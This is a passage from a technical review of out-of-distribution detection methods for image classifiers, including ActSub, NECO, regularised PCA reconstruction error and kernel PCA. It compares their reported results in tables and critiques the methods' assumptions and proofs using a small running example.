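5. Multiply the two as A^λ · B, where λ controls the influence of the insignificant part. A high product means ID. (Zöngür and colleagues use the opposite sign.)

Activation shaping, as in ReAct, changes individual elements of a feature before the final layer. SCALE multiplies the feature by a factor that depends on how much of its total lies in its largest elements. Two features that differ only in the null space of the classifier's weights have identical logits, but their largest elements can differ, so shaping may treat them differently. Removing the insignificant part of each feature before shaping reduces this inconsistency.

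The decisive energy also differs from the ordinary energy term. If p is one of the singular directions and falls in the insignificant part, every input's decisive logits average zero across the classes. Their energy then depends only on differences between logits, not on the common level, which affects both the ordinary energy term and ViM's α.

In the running example, the decisive part for k = 1 is the first coordinate. Without shaping, its energy is the usual energy term, which detects point 3. The insignificant parts of points 1, 3 and 4 lie within 12 degrees of the second axis, as those of most ID inputs do. Point 2's insignificant part lies 63 degrees from that axis, further than those of about 97% of ID inputs, so its direction identifies it as an outlier even though its length in the null space does not. ActSub misses (3, 20, 0.1), which length would detect, because its very long insignificant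 part points in an ordinary direction.

### Results of the combination

The main experiment used the ResNet-50, with SCALE as the shaping method. SUN and Places contain photographs of scenes. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 87.42 | 81.07 | 78.40 | 96.83 | 85.93 |
| SCALE on the whole feature | 98.17 | 95.02 | 92.26 | 97.37 | 95.71 |
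| Insignificant part alone | 91.77 | 87.43 | 82.08 | 98.33 | 89.90 |
| Decisive part alone | 98.67 | 96.48 | 95.05 | 89.09 | 94.80 |
| Both parts | 98.51 | 96.40 | 94.40 | 97.66 | 96.74 |

The combination lowered the average FPR95 from SCALE's 20.05% to 15.14%. All of its advantage over the decisive part alone comes from Textures, where the decisive score is weak and the insignificant score is strong. On the other three datasets, the decisive part alone did slightly better. Zöngür and colleagues claim the best results on all four datasets. That claim is too strong, because a kernel PCA detector in their comparison reached 98.14% on Textures.

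SUN and Places are also questionable as OOD data. Wang and colleagues found that many images in these sets are indistinguishable from ImageNet images. On the OpenOOD benchmark, which uses other datasets, ActSub raised SCALE's near-OOD AUROC from 81.36% to 84.24% and its far-OOD AUROC from 96.53% to 96.96%.

How much each part contributed depended on the network. On MobileNetV2, a smaller network, the insignificant part alone averaged 76.20%, although it reached 96.42% on Textures. The decisive part alone averaged 95.00%, and adding the insignificant part raised that to only 95.37%. On DenseNet-101, the gain over SCALE was 0.71 points for CIFAR-10 and 0.91 points for CIFAR-100.

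The version of *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) with a supplement adds results for a ViT, where ActSub was mostly not the best method. SCALE works poorly on this network, so Zöngür and colleagues also combined ActSub with GEN, a score based on the softmax probabilities. This combination reached an AUROC of 78.45% on near-OOD data and 91.62% on far-OOD data, below the relative Mahalanobis distance's 80.09% and 92.60%. It did have the lowest near-OOD FPR95, 64.10%.

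Unlike ViM, ActSub needs OOD examples to set λ. In the main experiments, Zöngür and colleagues used the near-OOD collection NINCO for validation and chose a λ of 2 for the ResNet-50 and 0.5 for MobileNetV2. They also tuned the shaping method on stylised pictures of ImageNet classes, which they counted as ID so that the decisive score would respond more to content than to style. Some of the gain over published SCALE results may come from this tuning.

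ActSub must also store training features, but not many. Replacing the random 10% of the training data with cluster centres equal in number to 0.1% of the training data lowered near-OOD AUROC from 84.24% to 83.73% and far-OOD AUROC from 96.96% to 96.85%. For cases where the training data is unavailable, *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives the subspace for feature reconstruction from the classifier's weights alone.

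### Where the signal lies, according to the ablations

Zöngür and colleagues claim that the insignificant directions reveal far-OOD inputs, and that shaping detects near-OOD inputs better when it is applied only to the decisive directions. They tested the first claim by computing the cosine score on different parts of the same ResNet-50 features. On far-OOD data, its AUROC was 92.74% for the insignificant part, 87.77% for the whole feature and 76.34% for the decisive part. On near-OOD data, the insignificant part had the lowest AUROC of the three, at 67.51%.

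The second claim also holds. Applying SCALE to the decisive part instead of the whole feature raised near-OOD AUROC from 81.36% to 84.90% but lowered far-OOD AUROC from 96.53% to 93.58%.

However, the insignificant subspace adds less to the final detector than one would expect from the separate scores. If the cosine score uses the whole feature and the decisive energy stays the same, the combination still reaches 84.11% on near-OOD data and 96.00% on far-OOD data. Restricting the cosine score to the insignificant part improves these figures by 0.13 and 0.96 points.

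Another ablation compared ways of dividing the feature space. The PCA versions keep 512 directions, which account for 95% of the variance. One of them, "PCA with p moved", forces the softmax-invariant direction into the PCA residual.

| Division | Insignificant, near-OOD | Insignificant, far-OOD | Both parts, near-OOD | Both parts, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 64.10 | 71.55 | 80.40 | 96.17 |
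| PCA with p moved | 65.68 | 90.62 | 80.69 | 96.73 |
| Null space and its complement | 66.43 | 92.20 | 80.04 | 96.78 |
| Singular values | 67.51 | 92.74 | 84.24 | 96.96 |

Moving a single direction, p, raised the far-OOD AUROC of the PCA residual by 19 points. Zöngür and colleagues take this as evidence that low variance differs from low influence on the output. The null space excludes p and still scores 92.20%, so p cannot be the main source of the far-OOD signal. It may instead give the residuals of ID inputs a common direction, which a cosine score needs.

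The comparison scores the direction of PCA residuals, whereas ViM uses their length and had a far-OOD AUROC of 92.68% on the same benchmark and network. The comparison therefore does not show that PCA residuals are poor at detecting far-OOD inputs. The advantage of singular values over the strict null space is clearer, but it is mainly in near-OOD detection and comes from the decisive part, whose AUROC rose from 81.68% to 84.90%.

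Zöngür and colleagues explain the insignificant directions by comparing them to features of a random network, which can be useful for other tasks. They argue that the loss does not depend on these directions, so training leaves them close to their random initial state. But only the gradient with respect to the feature itself is zero along these directions. The layers below share their weights across all feature directions, so an update that improves the logits also changes the feature in the null space. The ablations support the claim that these directions are useful, but not this explanation of how they arise.

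### Residuals measured from a class

The null space and the global PCA residual do not depend on which class an input resembles. *CORE* (2026) uses class information. It removes a feature's projection onto a class's weight vector, compares the direction of the remainder with the average remainder of that class, and combines this comparison with the energy term. The idea is that members of a class share properties that are not needed for classification, while an OOD input with similar logits may lack them.

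This requires the average remainder to be nonzero, since otherwise there is no direction to compare with. In the running example, it is zero for both classes because each class's mean lies exactly along its weight vector. Full neural collapse would produce the same alignment once the overall mean is subtracted, so *CORE* depends on collapse being incomplete.

Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Out of Distribution Samples using Class Centered Residual Energy*, combine PCA with the class weights instead. They subtract class means before finding a PCA basis that all classes share, which makes the basis reflect variation within classes. They then score the discarded low-variance directions. If the columns of Q are the leading directions and μ_c is the mean of class c, the class-centred residual is

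r_c = (I − QQᵀ)(z − μ_c)

and its energy, in the simplest form, is ‖r_c‖². (This is unrelated to the energy term of the logits.) A second score measures how well the residual of the selected class agrees with that class's weight vector.

The running example shows what the second score can add. The second coordinate varies most within each class, so with one leading direction, the residual contains the first and third coordinates. The table uses the nearest class and measures alignment by the cosine.

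| Point | Role | Residual energy | Alignment with the class weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary ID | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | OOD, outside the plane | 4.00 | 0 |
| 3 | OOD, between the classes | 7.85 | −0.999 |
| 4 | ID, strong response | 9.09 | 0.995 |

Residual energy alone ranks point 4 as the most unusual. Alignment separates it from point 3, because point 4's deviation from its class mean strengthens the prediction, while point 3's weakens it. With two leading directions, only the third coordinate would remain, so all four alignments would be zero and subtracting the class means would make no difference. Alignment and class-mean subtraction therefore help only if the discarded directions overlap with those that separate the classes.

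Gul and colleagues report better AUROC and FPR95 than strong baselines on both convolutional networks and transformers. They present their method as a correction to PCA detectors, which they say rely on high-variance directions and discard the useful signal. This is true of only some earlier detectors, since reconstruction error and ViM already score the discarded directions. Their method differs from earlier work by combining class centring with alignment to the classifier's weights.

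Better results for that combination do not show that the signal lies mainly in low-variance directions, because the alignment score also uses the classifier's weights. A direct test would measure energy in the leading directions in the same way and compare it with the residual energy, leaving out the alignment score. Di Salvo and colleagues made a similar comparison on cell images, and the results favoured the low-variance directions. However, they compared an autoencoder's reconstruction errors, and in experiments on classifier features the results varied between networks.

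## Correcting for feature length: regularised error and NECO

The residual norm depends on a feature's length as well as its direction. If a centred feature doubles in length without changing direction, its residual norm doubles too. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that this can make the residual norm, or PCA reconstruction error, nearly useless for OOD detection. They kept 256 of the 2,048 feature directions of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and computed the error for ID images and four OOD datasets (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures). The ID and OOD errors overlapped almost completely.

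Not every network has this problem. The residual alone worked well on the BiT network that Wang and colleagues tested, and the linear error worked well in the last layer of Ndiour and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. But Guan and colleagues' explanation applies to any residual score.

### Length times sine

A centred feature z − μ, its projection onto the principal subspace and its residual r form a right triangle, with the centred feature as the longest side. If θ is the angle between the centred feature and its projection, then

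‖r‖ = ‖z − μ‖ · sin θ

Guan and colleagues plotted both factors for the ResNet-50. The angle tended to be larger for OOD images, as expected, because PCA fits the subspace to ID features only. But the centred features of OOD images tended to be shorter. The larger angle raises the error and the shorter length lowers it, so the error is similar for ID and OOD images.

Points 3 and 4 of the running example show the same effect. OOD point 3 has a sine of 0.183 and a length of 0.55, so its error is 0.1. ID point 4 has a smaller sine, 0.047, but a length of 6.33, so its error is 0.3. The raw error therefore ranks the ID point as more unusual, although the OOD point is farther from the plane relative to its length.

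### Evidence that OOD features are shorter

Guan and colleagues also compared average squared lengths. For an OOD dataset, the average of ‖z − μ‖² is the sum of two parts:

- the variances of the feature's coordinates
- the squared differences between the OOD and ID means

For ID data the second part is zero. A shift of the mean can only make OOD features longer, so they are shorter on average only if their coordinates vary much less than those of ID features.

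The coordinates of a ReLU network have skewed distributions, and Guan and colleagues thought that this would distort the variance estimates. They therefore assumed an epsilon-skew-normal distribution, which joins two halves of normal curves with different widths. If σ² is the initial estimate and ε the skewness, between −1 and 1, the variance under this model is

σ² [1 + (3 − 8/π) ε²]

They set ε to −1 for the OOD data, which raises the variances by about 45%, and to 0 for the ID data, which leaves them unchanged. The average squared length was still highest for ImageNet, at 393.2, compared with 388.2 for Textures, 370.0 for iNaturalist, 335.1 for SUN and 333.8 for Places.

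This correction is unnecessary, because the usual sample variance is also unbiased for skewed distributions. It doesn't undermine the conclusion, because it favours the OOD data and the ID features are still longer. The plotted lengths are more direct evidence. But both pieces of evidence concern averages for one network, and Guan and colleagues do not explain why OOD features vary less.

Training may explain this. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) explains that cross-entropy loss pushes features to be long, because longer features give larger logits. Images unlike the training data may not trigger such a strong response, though the paper adds that unrecognisable images can also activate a network's filters. *DAVIS* (2026) found that the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the activations were higher for ID than for OOD images in most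 feature dimensions.

*Mahalanobis++* disputes that this is a general rule. Mueller and Hein attribute the earlier observations mostly to simple networks trained for very long. In the modern networks they examined, feature lengths vary strongly both between and within ID classes, so length may differ more among ID images than between ID and OOD images. They do confirm that short features can make OOD images harder to detect. The Mahalanobis distance detected fewer OOD images when they artificially shortened the features of those images, and more when they lengthened them. Plain black or single-colour images activate a network weakly and produce short features, which may be why they often escape detection even though they seem easy to detect.

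### The regularised error

Guan and colleagues divide the error by the length of the feature:

ρ(z) = ‖r‖ / ‖z‖

They call this the regularised reconstruction error. (They write it as r, which here denotes the residual vector.) The denominator is the length of the original feature, not of the centred one, so ρ is not exactly the sine:

ρ(z) = sin θ · ‖z − μ‖ / ‖z‖

The two are equal if the mean feature is zero, as in the running example. In a ReLU network no coordinate is negative, so the mean lies away from the origin. As a feature shrinks towards zero, ‖z − μ‖ approaches ‖μ‖ and the second factor grows without limit. The regularised error can therefore still depend on length, but in the opposite direction, so very short features look more unusual.

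Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* by changing the order of the steps. They scale every feature to length one first, then subtract the mean of the scaled features and measure the reconstruction error. Feature length then has no effect on the error, and long features cannot dominate the choice of subspace. Their detector also differs in that it learns its subspaces during training, with the help of outlier images.

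The table shows the regularised error for the running example. Its last column combines ρ with the energy term, as explained below, and a high value there means ID.

| Point | Role | Residual norm | Feature length | ρ | (1 − ρ) × energy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary ID | 0.1 | 3.16 | 0.032 | 2.91 |
| 2 | OOD, outside the plane | 2 | 3.74 | 0.535 | 1.40 |
| 3 | OOD, between the classes | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.183 | 0.58 |
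| 4 | ID, strong response | 0.3 | 6.33 | 0.047 | 5.72 |
| 95% threshold | | about 0.39 | | about 0.13 | about 1.3 |

The regularised error ranks both OOD points above both ID points, and its threshold separates the two groups. It detects point 3 mainly because that point lies close to the origin, where even an ordinary residual from the plane is a large share of the point's length.

The same division can also hide outliers. The feature (3, 20, 0.1), an outlier within the plane, has a ρ of 0.005. Because it is unusually long, it looks more typical than any of the four points.

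### Fusion with the energy term

Guan and colleagues found that ρ alone still separated ID from OOD images only weakly on the ResNet-50. They use it mainly to adjust other scores, in particular the energy term:

D(z) = (1 − ρ(z)) · log Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ)

A high D suggests an ID input. Longer features usually produce larger logits, so the energy term makes the score depend on length again, but a long feature now counts as evidence for ID instead of for OOD, as it did in the raw error.

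Multiplying the two parts avoids a weight like ViM's α, but the result still depends on the zero level of the logits. If both logits of the toy classifier were lower by 5, its predictions would not change, but the energy terms of points 1 and 2 would be about −2. A smaller factor brings a negative number closer to zero, so the OOD point (point 2) would score −0.93 and look more familiar than the ID point (point 1), which would score −1.93.

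With the original logits, D ranks the four points correctly. Its threshold rejects point 3 but narrowly accepts point 2, which scores lower than about 93% of ID inputs. ViM made the opposite mistake, accepting point 3 and rejecting point 2.

Guan and colleagues multiplied several existing scores on the ResNet-50 by 1 − ρ, including ReAct, the energy term computed after capping large feature values. The table gives AUROC in percent without and with this factor.

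| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 87.74 → 88.95 | 80.86 → 82.71 | 79.76 → 80.87 | 79.61 → 85.86 | 81.99 → 84.60 |
| Energy | 89.95 → 91.09 | 85.89 → 87.55 | 82.86 → 84.00 | 85.99 → 92.59 | 86.17 → 88.81 |
| ReAct | 96.22 → 97.97 | 94.20 → 95.80 | 91.58 → 93.39 | 89.80 → 95.95 | 92.95 → 95.78 |

The factor also cut ReAct's average FPR95 from 31.43% to 18.66%. ViM had an average AUROC of 85.83% in the same comparison.

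Much of the gain comes from Textures, as it did for ViM. Without that dataset, the factor adds 1.3 points to the energy term on average instead of 2.6, and 1.7 points to ReAct instead of 2.8. According to their supplement, Guan and colleagues used all 47 texture categories, including those that Wang and colleagues had removed because they overlap with ImageNet classes.

Guan and colleagues' results contain exceptions to their claim that the factor improves every score on every OOD dataset. On MobileNetV2, the factor lowered the AUROC of BATS, a method that limits features to a typical range, from 91.50% to 90.86% on iNaturalist and from 82.83% to 82.60% on Places.

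Results on small images were more mixed. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the factor raised ReAct's average AUROC over seven OOD datasets from 88.14% to 90.04%. AUROC rose from 92.22% to 95.08% on house numbers and from 87.65% to 92.53% on textures, but fell from 87.19% to 86.49% on Tiny ImageNet and from 79.73% to 76.73% on Places365. It also fell on Tiny ImageNet and Places365 with a Wide ResNet. These two datasets consist of ordinary photographs of objects or scenes, so the correction may help least when OOD images resemble the training images.

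Guan and colleagues chose k so that the subspace kept around 90% of what they call the feature signal. This gave 256 directions for the ResNet-50 and nine for the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. Nine is also the number of dimensions that ten fully collapsed classes would span. When they varied k on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the results were stable over a wide range. The AUROC declined slowly as k decreased, but the method still worked well when the subspace kept only 70% of the signal.

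### NECO and orthogonality to the class means

NECO, the detector that Ben Ammar and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses nearly the same ratio but derives it from neural collapse. They claim that collapse also affects OOD data. As training proceeds, they argue, the mean feature of an OOD dataset becomes orthogonal to the mean feature μ_c of every ID class:

μ_cᵀ μ_OOD / (‖μ_c‖ ‖μ_OOD‖) → 0

The left side is the cosine of the angle between the two means. To test the claim, they trained a ResNet-18 and a ViT on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as OOD data. At regular intervals during training, they averaged the absolute value of this cosine over all classes. The average fell for both networks and reached much lower values for the ViT.

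The activation function may explain part of this difference. In a ReLU network, neither mean has negative coordinates, so the two means can be exactly orthogonal only if every coordinate is zero in at least one of them. The final features of a ViT can have negative coordinates, so positive and negative products can cancel in the dot product.

On ImageNet, the orthogonality was mostly present before fine-tuning. For a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, the average cosine was already about 0.2 or lower for every OOD dataset when fine-tuning started, and it decreased only slightly afterwards. Ben Ammar and colleagues believe that pre-training causes collapse to begin early.

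If OOD features are orthogonal to the class means, their projections onto the subspace that the class means span should be short. NECO measures the projection's share of the feature's length, with the leading k principal components of the ID features as the columns of P:

NECO(z) = ‖Pᵀz‖ / ‖z‖

The ratio lies between 0 and 1, and a high value suggests an ID input. NuSA uses a ratio of the same form but projects the feature onto the span of the classifier's weight vectors. At full neural collapse, the weights line up with the class means, so the two methods would use almost the same subspace.

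### What the theorem proves

Ben Ammar and colleagues support the score with a theorem. They assume that the features of each class have collapsed to a point, that the class means have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles, and that the OOD mean is orthogonal to all of them. They conclude that for some small k, the NECO ratio is zero for the OOD mean but not for any nonzero ID feature.

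The published proof relies on the false lemma that two orthogonal vectors remain orthogonal after projection onto a PCA subspace. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but both project to (1, 0) on the first axis. The lemma's proof treats PPᵀ as the identity matrix, which is correct only if PCA keeps every direction.

The claim about the OOD mean doesn't need the lemma. Under full collapse, the ID features are the class means, so their principal components lie in the span of those means. A vector orthogonal to all the class means is orthogonal to that whole span, so its projection onto the principal components is zero. The claim therefore follows mostly from the orthogonality assumption.

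The theorem also concerns only the mean of the OOD features, as Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the toy classifier has fully collapsed, with its ID features at (3, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 0), and that half the OOD features are at (3, 0, 0.1) and half at (−3, 0, 0.1). Their mean, (0, 0, 0.1), is orthogonal to both class means and has a NECO ratio of zero for k = 1, but each OOD feature has a ratio of 0.999.

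To extend the argument to individual inputs, Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest that OOD features form their own cluster, orthogonal to the ID classes. They measured the within-class spread of OOD features relative to the distances between class means and found that it grew or settled at a higher level than for ID data. They interpret this as a sign that the OOD classes merge into one cluster. But the OOD features could equally be spread widely around the common mean, in which case we could infer little about a single input from the mean's position. Their plots of the first two principal components are better evidence, since the OOD features lie near the origin and the ID classes form separate clusters around it. However, these plots don't show how long the projections are in the remaining directions of the subspace.

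### The largest logit and the results

For vision transformers in the main experiments, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the input's largest logit, which they describe as a calibration that also adds information about the classes. Their formula for NECO and their pseudocode omit this factor, so a detector implemented from those alone would be different. An appendix compares the two versions on ImageNet and also includes a ResNet-50. The table gives the average AUROC over five OOD datasets, in percent.

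| Network | Largest logit alone | Ratio alone | Ratio × largest logit | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 92.99 | 91.51 | 94.05 | 93.56 (ViM) |
| SwinV2 | 76.75 | 78.31 | 80.56 | 81.44 (ReAct) |
| DeiT | 75.86 | 60.10 | 77.44 | 81.57 (Mahalanobis) |
| ResNet-50 | 69.54 | 71.85 | 78.89 | 80.74 (KL Matching) |

Multiplying the ratio by the logit worked better than using either alone on all four networks, so the two complement each other. But on the ViT and DeiT the logit did better than the ratio, which means the good results there do not come mainly from the geometry in the theorem. Ben Ammar and colleagues attribute the weak ratio on ViT to its 768 feature dimensions, which are too few for a thousand class means to form the ideal arrangement. They suggest that DeiT may collapse less because it is trained partly to imitate another network.

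NECO compares better with other methods on FPR95, where it had the lowest average on all three transformers. On SwinV2, its average was 59.19%, compared with 66.66% for the next-best method.

These comparisons favour NECO because Ben Ammar and colleagues chose its subspace dimension separately for each network and OOD dataset, taking the value with the lowest FPR95 on that dataset. For the ViT, they chose 140 for ImageNet-O and 490 for iNaturalist. They also tuned some baselines, such as the cap in ReAct, but report one setting per network for those. Tuning the dimension per dataset could account for NECO's lead over ViM on the ViT, which was only half a point of AUROC. They state that performance is fairly stable above a certain dimension and recommend keeping 90% of the variance when no OOD data are available.

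The chosen dimensions also fit poorly with the theory. Under full collapse, the features of ten classes span at most ten directions, but for networks trained on CIFAR-10 the best dimension ranged from 40 to 250. Either the networks were far from full collapse, or the ratio works partly for other reasons.

On CIFAR, NECO barely differed from NuSA when both used a ResNet-18. NECO's average AUROC was 91.27% and NuSA's was 90.71% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, and 79.42% and 79.38% with CIFAR-100. NECO's weakest case was CIFAR-10 as OOD data for a network trained on CIFAR-100, where it reached 70.26%, compared with 75.35% for the top softmax probability. The two datasets have different classes, so similarity between their images is a more likely reason for this than the one Ben Ammar and colleagues give, which is that CIFAR-100 contains all the labels of CIFAR-10.

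### Why the two ratios rank inputs alike

The regularised error measures the share of a feature outside the principal subspace, and NECO measures the share inside it. Suppose that both use the same subspace and measure features from the same centre. The squared lengths of the parts inside and outside the subspace add up to the squared length of the feature, so dividing by that total gives

NECO² + ρ² = 1

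NECO is then cos θ and ρ is sin θ. NECO falls as ρ rises, so both give the same ranking of inputs from most to least in-distribution and have the same AUROC and FPR95. In the running example, the NECO ratios are 0.9995, 0.845, 0.983 and 0.999, which give the same ranking as ρ.

Guan and colleagues subtract the mean feature in the numerator but not in the denominator, and the formula published by Ben Ammar and colleagues does not subtract it at all. The identity is therefore only approximate for the two detectors as published, and the approximation error grows with the distance between the mean feature and the origin.

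Even with a common centre, the detectors differ once they include the logits. Guan and colleagues multiply a logit-based score by 1 − ρ, which falls steadily as ρ grows. NECO's factor is √(1 − ρ²), which barely changes while ρ is small. For a subspace that keeps 90% of the variance, an ID feature typically has a ρ of about 0.32. If its squared residual doubles while its total length stays the same, 1 − ρ drops by 19% and NECO's factor drops by 6%.

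For example, point 2's NECO ratio multiplied by its largest logit is 2.54, and about a third of ID inputs score lower. With 1 − ρ and the energy term, only about 7% did. The choice between sine and cosine therefore changes how much the residual affects the score, even though neither formula includes an explicit weight for it.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

*GradPCA* (2025) cites Guan and colleagues' observation that the angle is often more informative than the size of the residual. It applies the NECO form of the ratio to centred gradients instead of features.

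*Unpacking Softmax* (2025) tested the link between orthogonality and detection by raising the softmax temperature, the constant that divides the logits, during training. A higher temperature lowered the rank of the features and brought the OOD mean closer to orthogonality with the class means. NECO then separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better, whichever of the two was in-distribution. This agrees with the account of Ben Ammar and colleagues, but the temperature changed the rank and the angles together, so the improvement may not come from orthogonality alone. The networks trained at a higher temperature also generalised less well to OOD data.

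Two other papers question whether detectors should rely on this geometry. *BootOOD* (2025) objects that methods like NECO assume a strong separation in angle between ID and OOD features. Because collapse makes the features of all ID classes similar in length, it uses a small additional network head to separate ID from OOD features by length instead. *BootOOD* therefore treats length as the main evidence, whereas Guan and colleagues divide it out of the error. The two approaches are compatible if OOD features are shorter, since the energy term in the fused score also rewards length.

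*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse causes some failures. Collapse concentrates the variation of features in a few directions, which helps to separate the classes but, according to the paper, makes the network insensitive to simple geometric structures. Ben Ammar and colleagues had expected the ID information that NECO uses to become stronger as networks improve. If the newer argument is right, stronger collapse could improve detection of unfamiliar objects but make simple patterns harder to detect.

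Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier benchmarked 22 scores, including NECO and PCA reconstruction error. On VGG-13, a convolutional network that was close to collapse, NECO was often among the best detectors, though less often than the energy term. On fine-tuned ViTs, whose class means lined up much less closely with the classifier's weights, reconstruction error and the residual scores were among the best. NECO and the regularised error contain the same information when they share a subspace and a centre, so a difference like this probably depends on the choice of centre, the number of directions and the use of the logits.

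Results for the reconstruction error also depended on the choice of subspace. Fitting a separate PCA to each class and using the one for the class the network predicts improved results in all 32 comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on ViTs.

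## Kernel PCA and PCA on gradients

The reconstruction error depends on both the space in which PCA is applied and the subspace it finds there. Two detectors keep this error but replace the feature with another vector before running PCA. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) uses a nonlinear function of the feature, and *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights.

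### Why raw features fail, and two kernels

Fang and colleagues start from the failure that Guan and colleagues reported. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, plain PCA error had an average AUROC of 57.46% over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, and it was below 50% on SUN and Places. Fang and colleagues suggest that ID and OOD features are not linearly separable. Their evidence is that the two groups overlap in a t-SNE plot, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions. Such plots distort distances and straight lines, so this overlap does not show that a linear method must fail.

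To find a better space, Fang and colleagues examined KNN, a nearest-neighbour detector. KNN scales every feature z to length one, giving s = z/‖z‖, and measures the Euclidean distance to the nearest training features. It works much worse without the scaling. Fang and colleagues turned the scaling and the distance into two kernels.

- The cosine kernel is sᵀs′, the cosine of the angle between two features. Using it amounts to running PCA on s instead of z. They call this detector CoP.
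- The cosine-Gaussian kernel is exp(−γ‖s − s′‖²), the RBF kernel applied to scaled features. They call this detector CoRP.

In the running example, scaling turns the residual into the regularised error. The ID features are distributed symmetrically around the origin, so the scaled features still average to zero and their principal plane is still that of the first two coordinates. The residual norm of s is therefore |z₃|/‖z‖. The errors of the four points are 0.032, 0.535, 0.183 and 0.047, the same as their values of ρ in the previous section. In a real network, the CoP error and ρ differ somewhat because CoP subtracts the mean of the scaled features and fits a new subspace to them.

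Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in an extended paper also called *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the benefit of scaling to the centring step. ID and OOD features differ in length, so subtracting the ID mean leaves the OOD features off-centre, and scaling brings the two means closer. But a detector does not need OOD features to be centred, and it could use the distance between the means as evidence. Guan and colleagues' explanation, that short OOD features have small errors, better fits the AUROCs below 50%.

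### Random cosines instead of a kernel matrix

For ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images, the kernel matrix would have about 1.6 trillion entries. CoRP avoids it with random Fourier features, an explicit map ψ with M coordinates:

ψᵢ(s) = √(2/M) · cos(ωᵢᵀs + φᵢ)

The entries of each ωᵢ are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2γ, and each φᵢ is a random angle between 0 and 2π. Multiplying the cosines for s and s′ gives one term that depends on ωᵢᵀ(s − s′) and another that averages to zero over φᵢ. The average of the first term is exp(−γ‖s − s′‖²), so ψ(s)ᵀψ(s′) approximates the kernel, and the approximation improves as M grows.

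The detector then works as follows.

1. Scale each training feature to length one and apply ψ.
2. Fit ordinary PCA to the mapped features. With M = 4,096, the covariance matrix has 16.8 million entries, however many images there are.
3. For a new input, compute the reconstruction error of ψ(s) and use it as the score.

This also avoids the pre-image problem that Ndiour and colleagues faced, because the error is a distance in the mapped space and nothing has to be mapped back.

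The nonlinear map can reveal outliers inside the principal plane, such as (3, 20, 0.1). After scaling, this point lies almost on a circle in that plane, so its linear residual is only 0.005. With γ = 2, however, its kernel similarity to the nearest class mean is 0.03, compared with 0.81 for point 1. A subspace fitted to the mapped ID features may therefore reconstruct it poorly, depending on γ and the number of directions kept. If γ is very large, all mapped features are nearly orthogonal and PCA finds no structure. If γ is very small, the errors approach those of linear PCA. Fang and colleagues recommend tuning γ carefully for each ID dataset and list this manual tuning as a limitation.

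They also tried the kernel-matrix version on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and found that it detected OOD inputs worse than the explicit maps. This comparison is doubtful. If a is a unit eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue λ, and κ holds the kernel values between the new input and the training images, the input's coordinate along the corresponding principal direction is aᵀκ/√λ. Their formula omits the division by √λ, which reduces the weight of the directions with the least variance.

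The extended paper adds a second map, the Nyström approximation, which compares each input with a limited set of training images called landmarks. Fang and colleagues use the training images with the lowest energy terms as landmarks, reasoning that these lie near the boundary between ID and OOD data and would otherwise be poorly covered. An input unlike every landmark has kernel values near zero and maps close to the origin, so all such inputs get nearly the same error. This may be a simpler reason to want landmarks near the boundary.

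### How much comes from scaling

Fang and colleagues' ablation on the ResNet-50 separates the effect of scaling from that of the nonlinear map. The table gives AUROC in percent, with the average FPR95 in the last column.

| Space in which PCA works | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 52.01 | 44.86 | 45.19 | 87.77 | 57.46 | 84.41 |
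| Gaussian kernel, no scaling | 50.83 | 50.33 | 50.46 | 50.80 | 50.60 | 94.88 |
| Scaled features (CoP) | 83.41 | 79.93 | 73.83 | 98.29 | 83.86 | 58.40 |
| Scaling and Gaussian kernel (CoRP) | 89.32 | 83.74 | 78.91 | 98.14 | 87.53 | 48.60 |

Scaling raised the average AUROC by 26.4 points, and the Gaussian kernel added another 3.7. Raw features therefore failed mostly because of their length, and a flat subspace works far better once the length is removed. The kernel helped more at the 95% threshold, where it cut the average FPR95 by almost ten points.

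Without feature scaling, the Gaussian kernel was no better than guessing. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the difference in length between ID and OOD features, but the scale of the distances alone may explain it. Guan and colleagues measured an average squared distance of about 393 between ImageNet features and their mean in a ResNet-50, so the squared distance between two ID features is typically about 786. With γ between 0.5 and 5, the range tested for scaled features, their similarity would be practically zero. A much smaller γ might work better.

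Not every nonlinear kernel improves detection. After scaling, replacing the Gaussian kernel with a Laplacian one lowered the average AUROC to 80.60%, and replacing it with a polynomial one lowered it to 77.95%. Both are below the 83.86% from scaling alone.

The Gaussian kernel raised the average AUROC from 91.20% to 94.95% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. It helped most on Places365 (80.24% to 89.14%) and iSUN, another collection of scenes (88.74% to 96.26%), but slightly reduced the AUROC on house numbers. When the networks were trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, the kernel added only 0.62 points on ImageNet and 0.30 on CIFAR-10.

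The errors can be compared more directly with the regularised error when they are fused with other scores. Fang and colleagues fused the two using Guan and colleagues' rule, which multiplies each score by one minus the error. The table gives the average AUROC on the ResNet-50.

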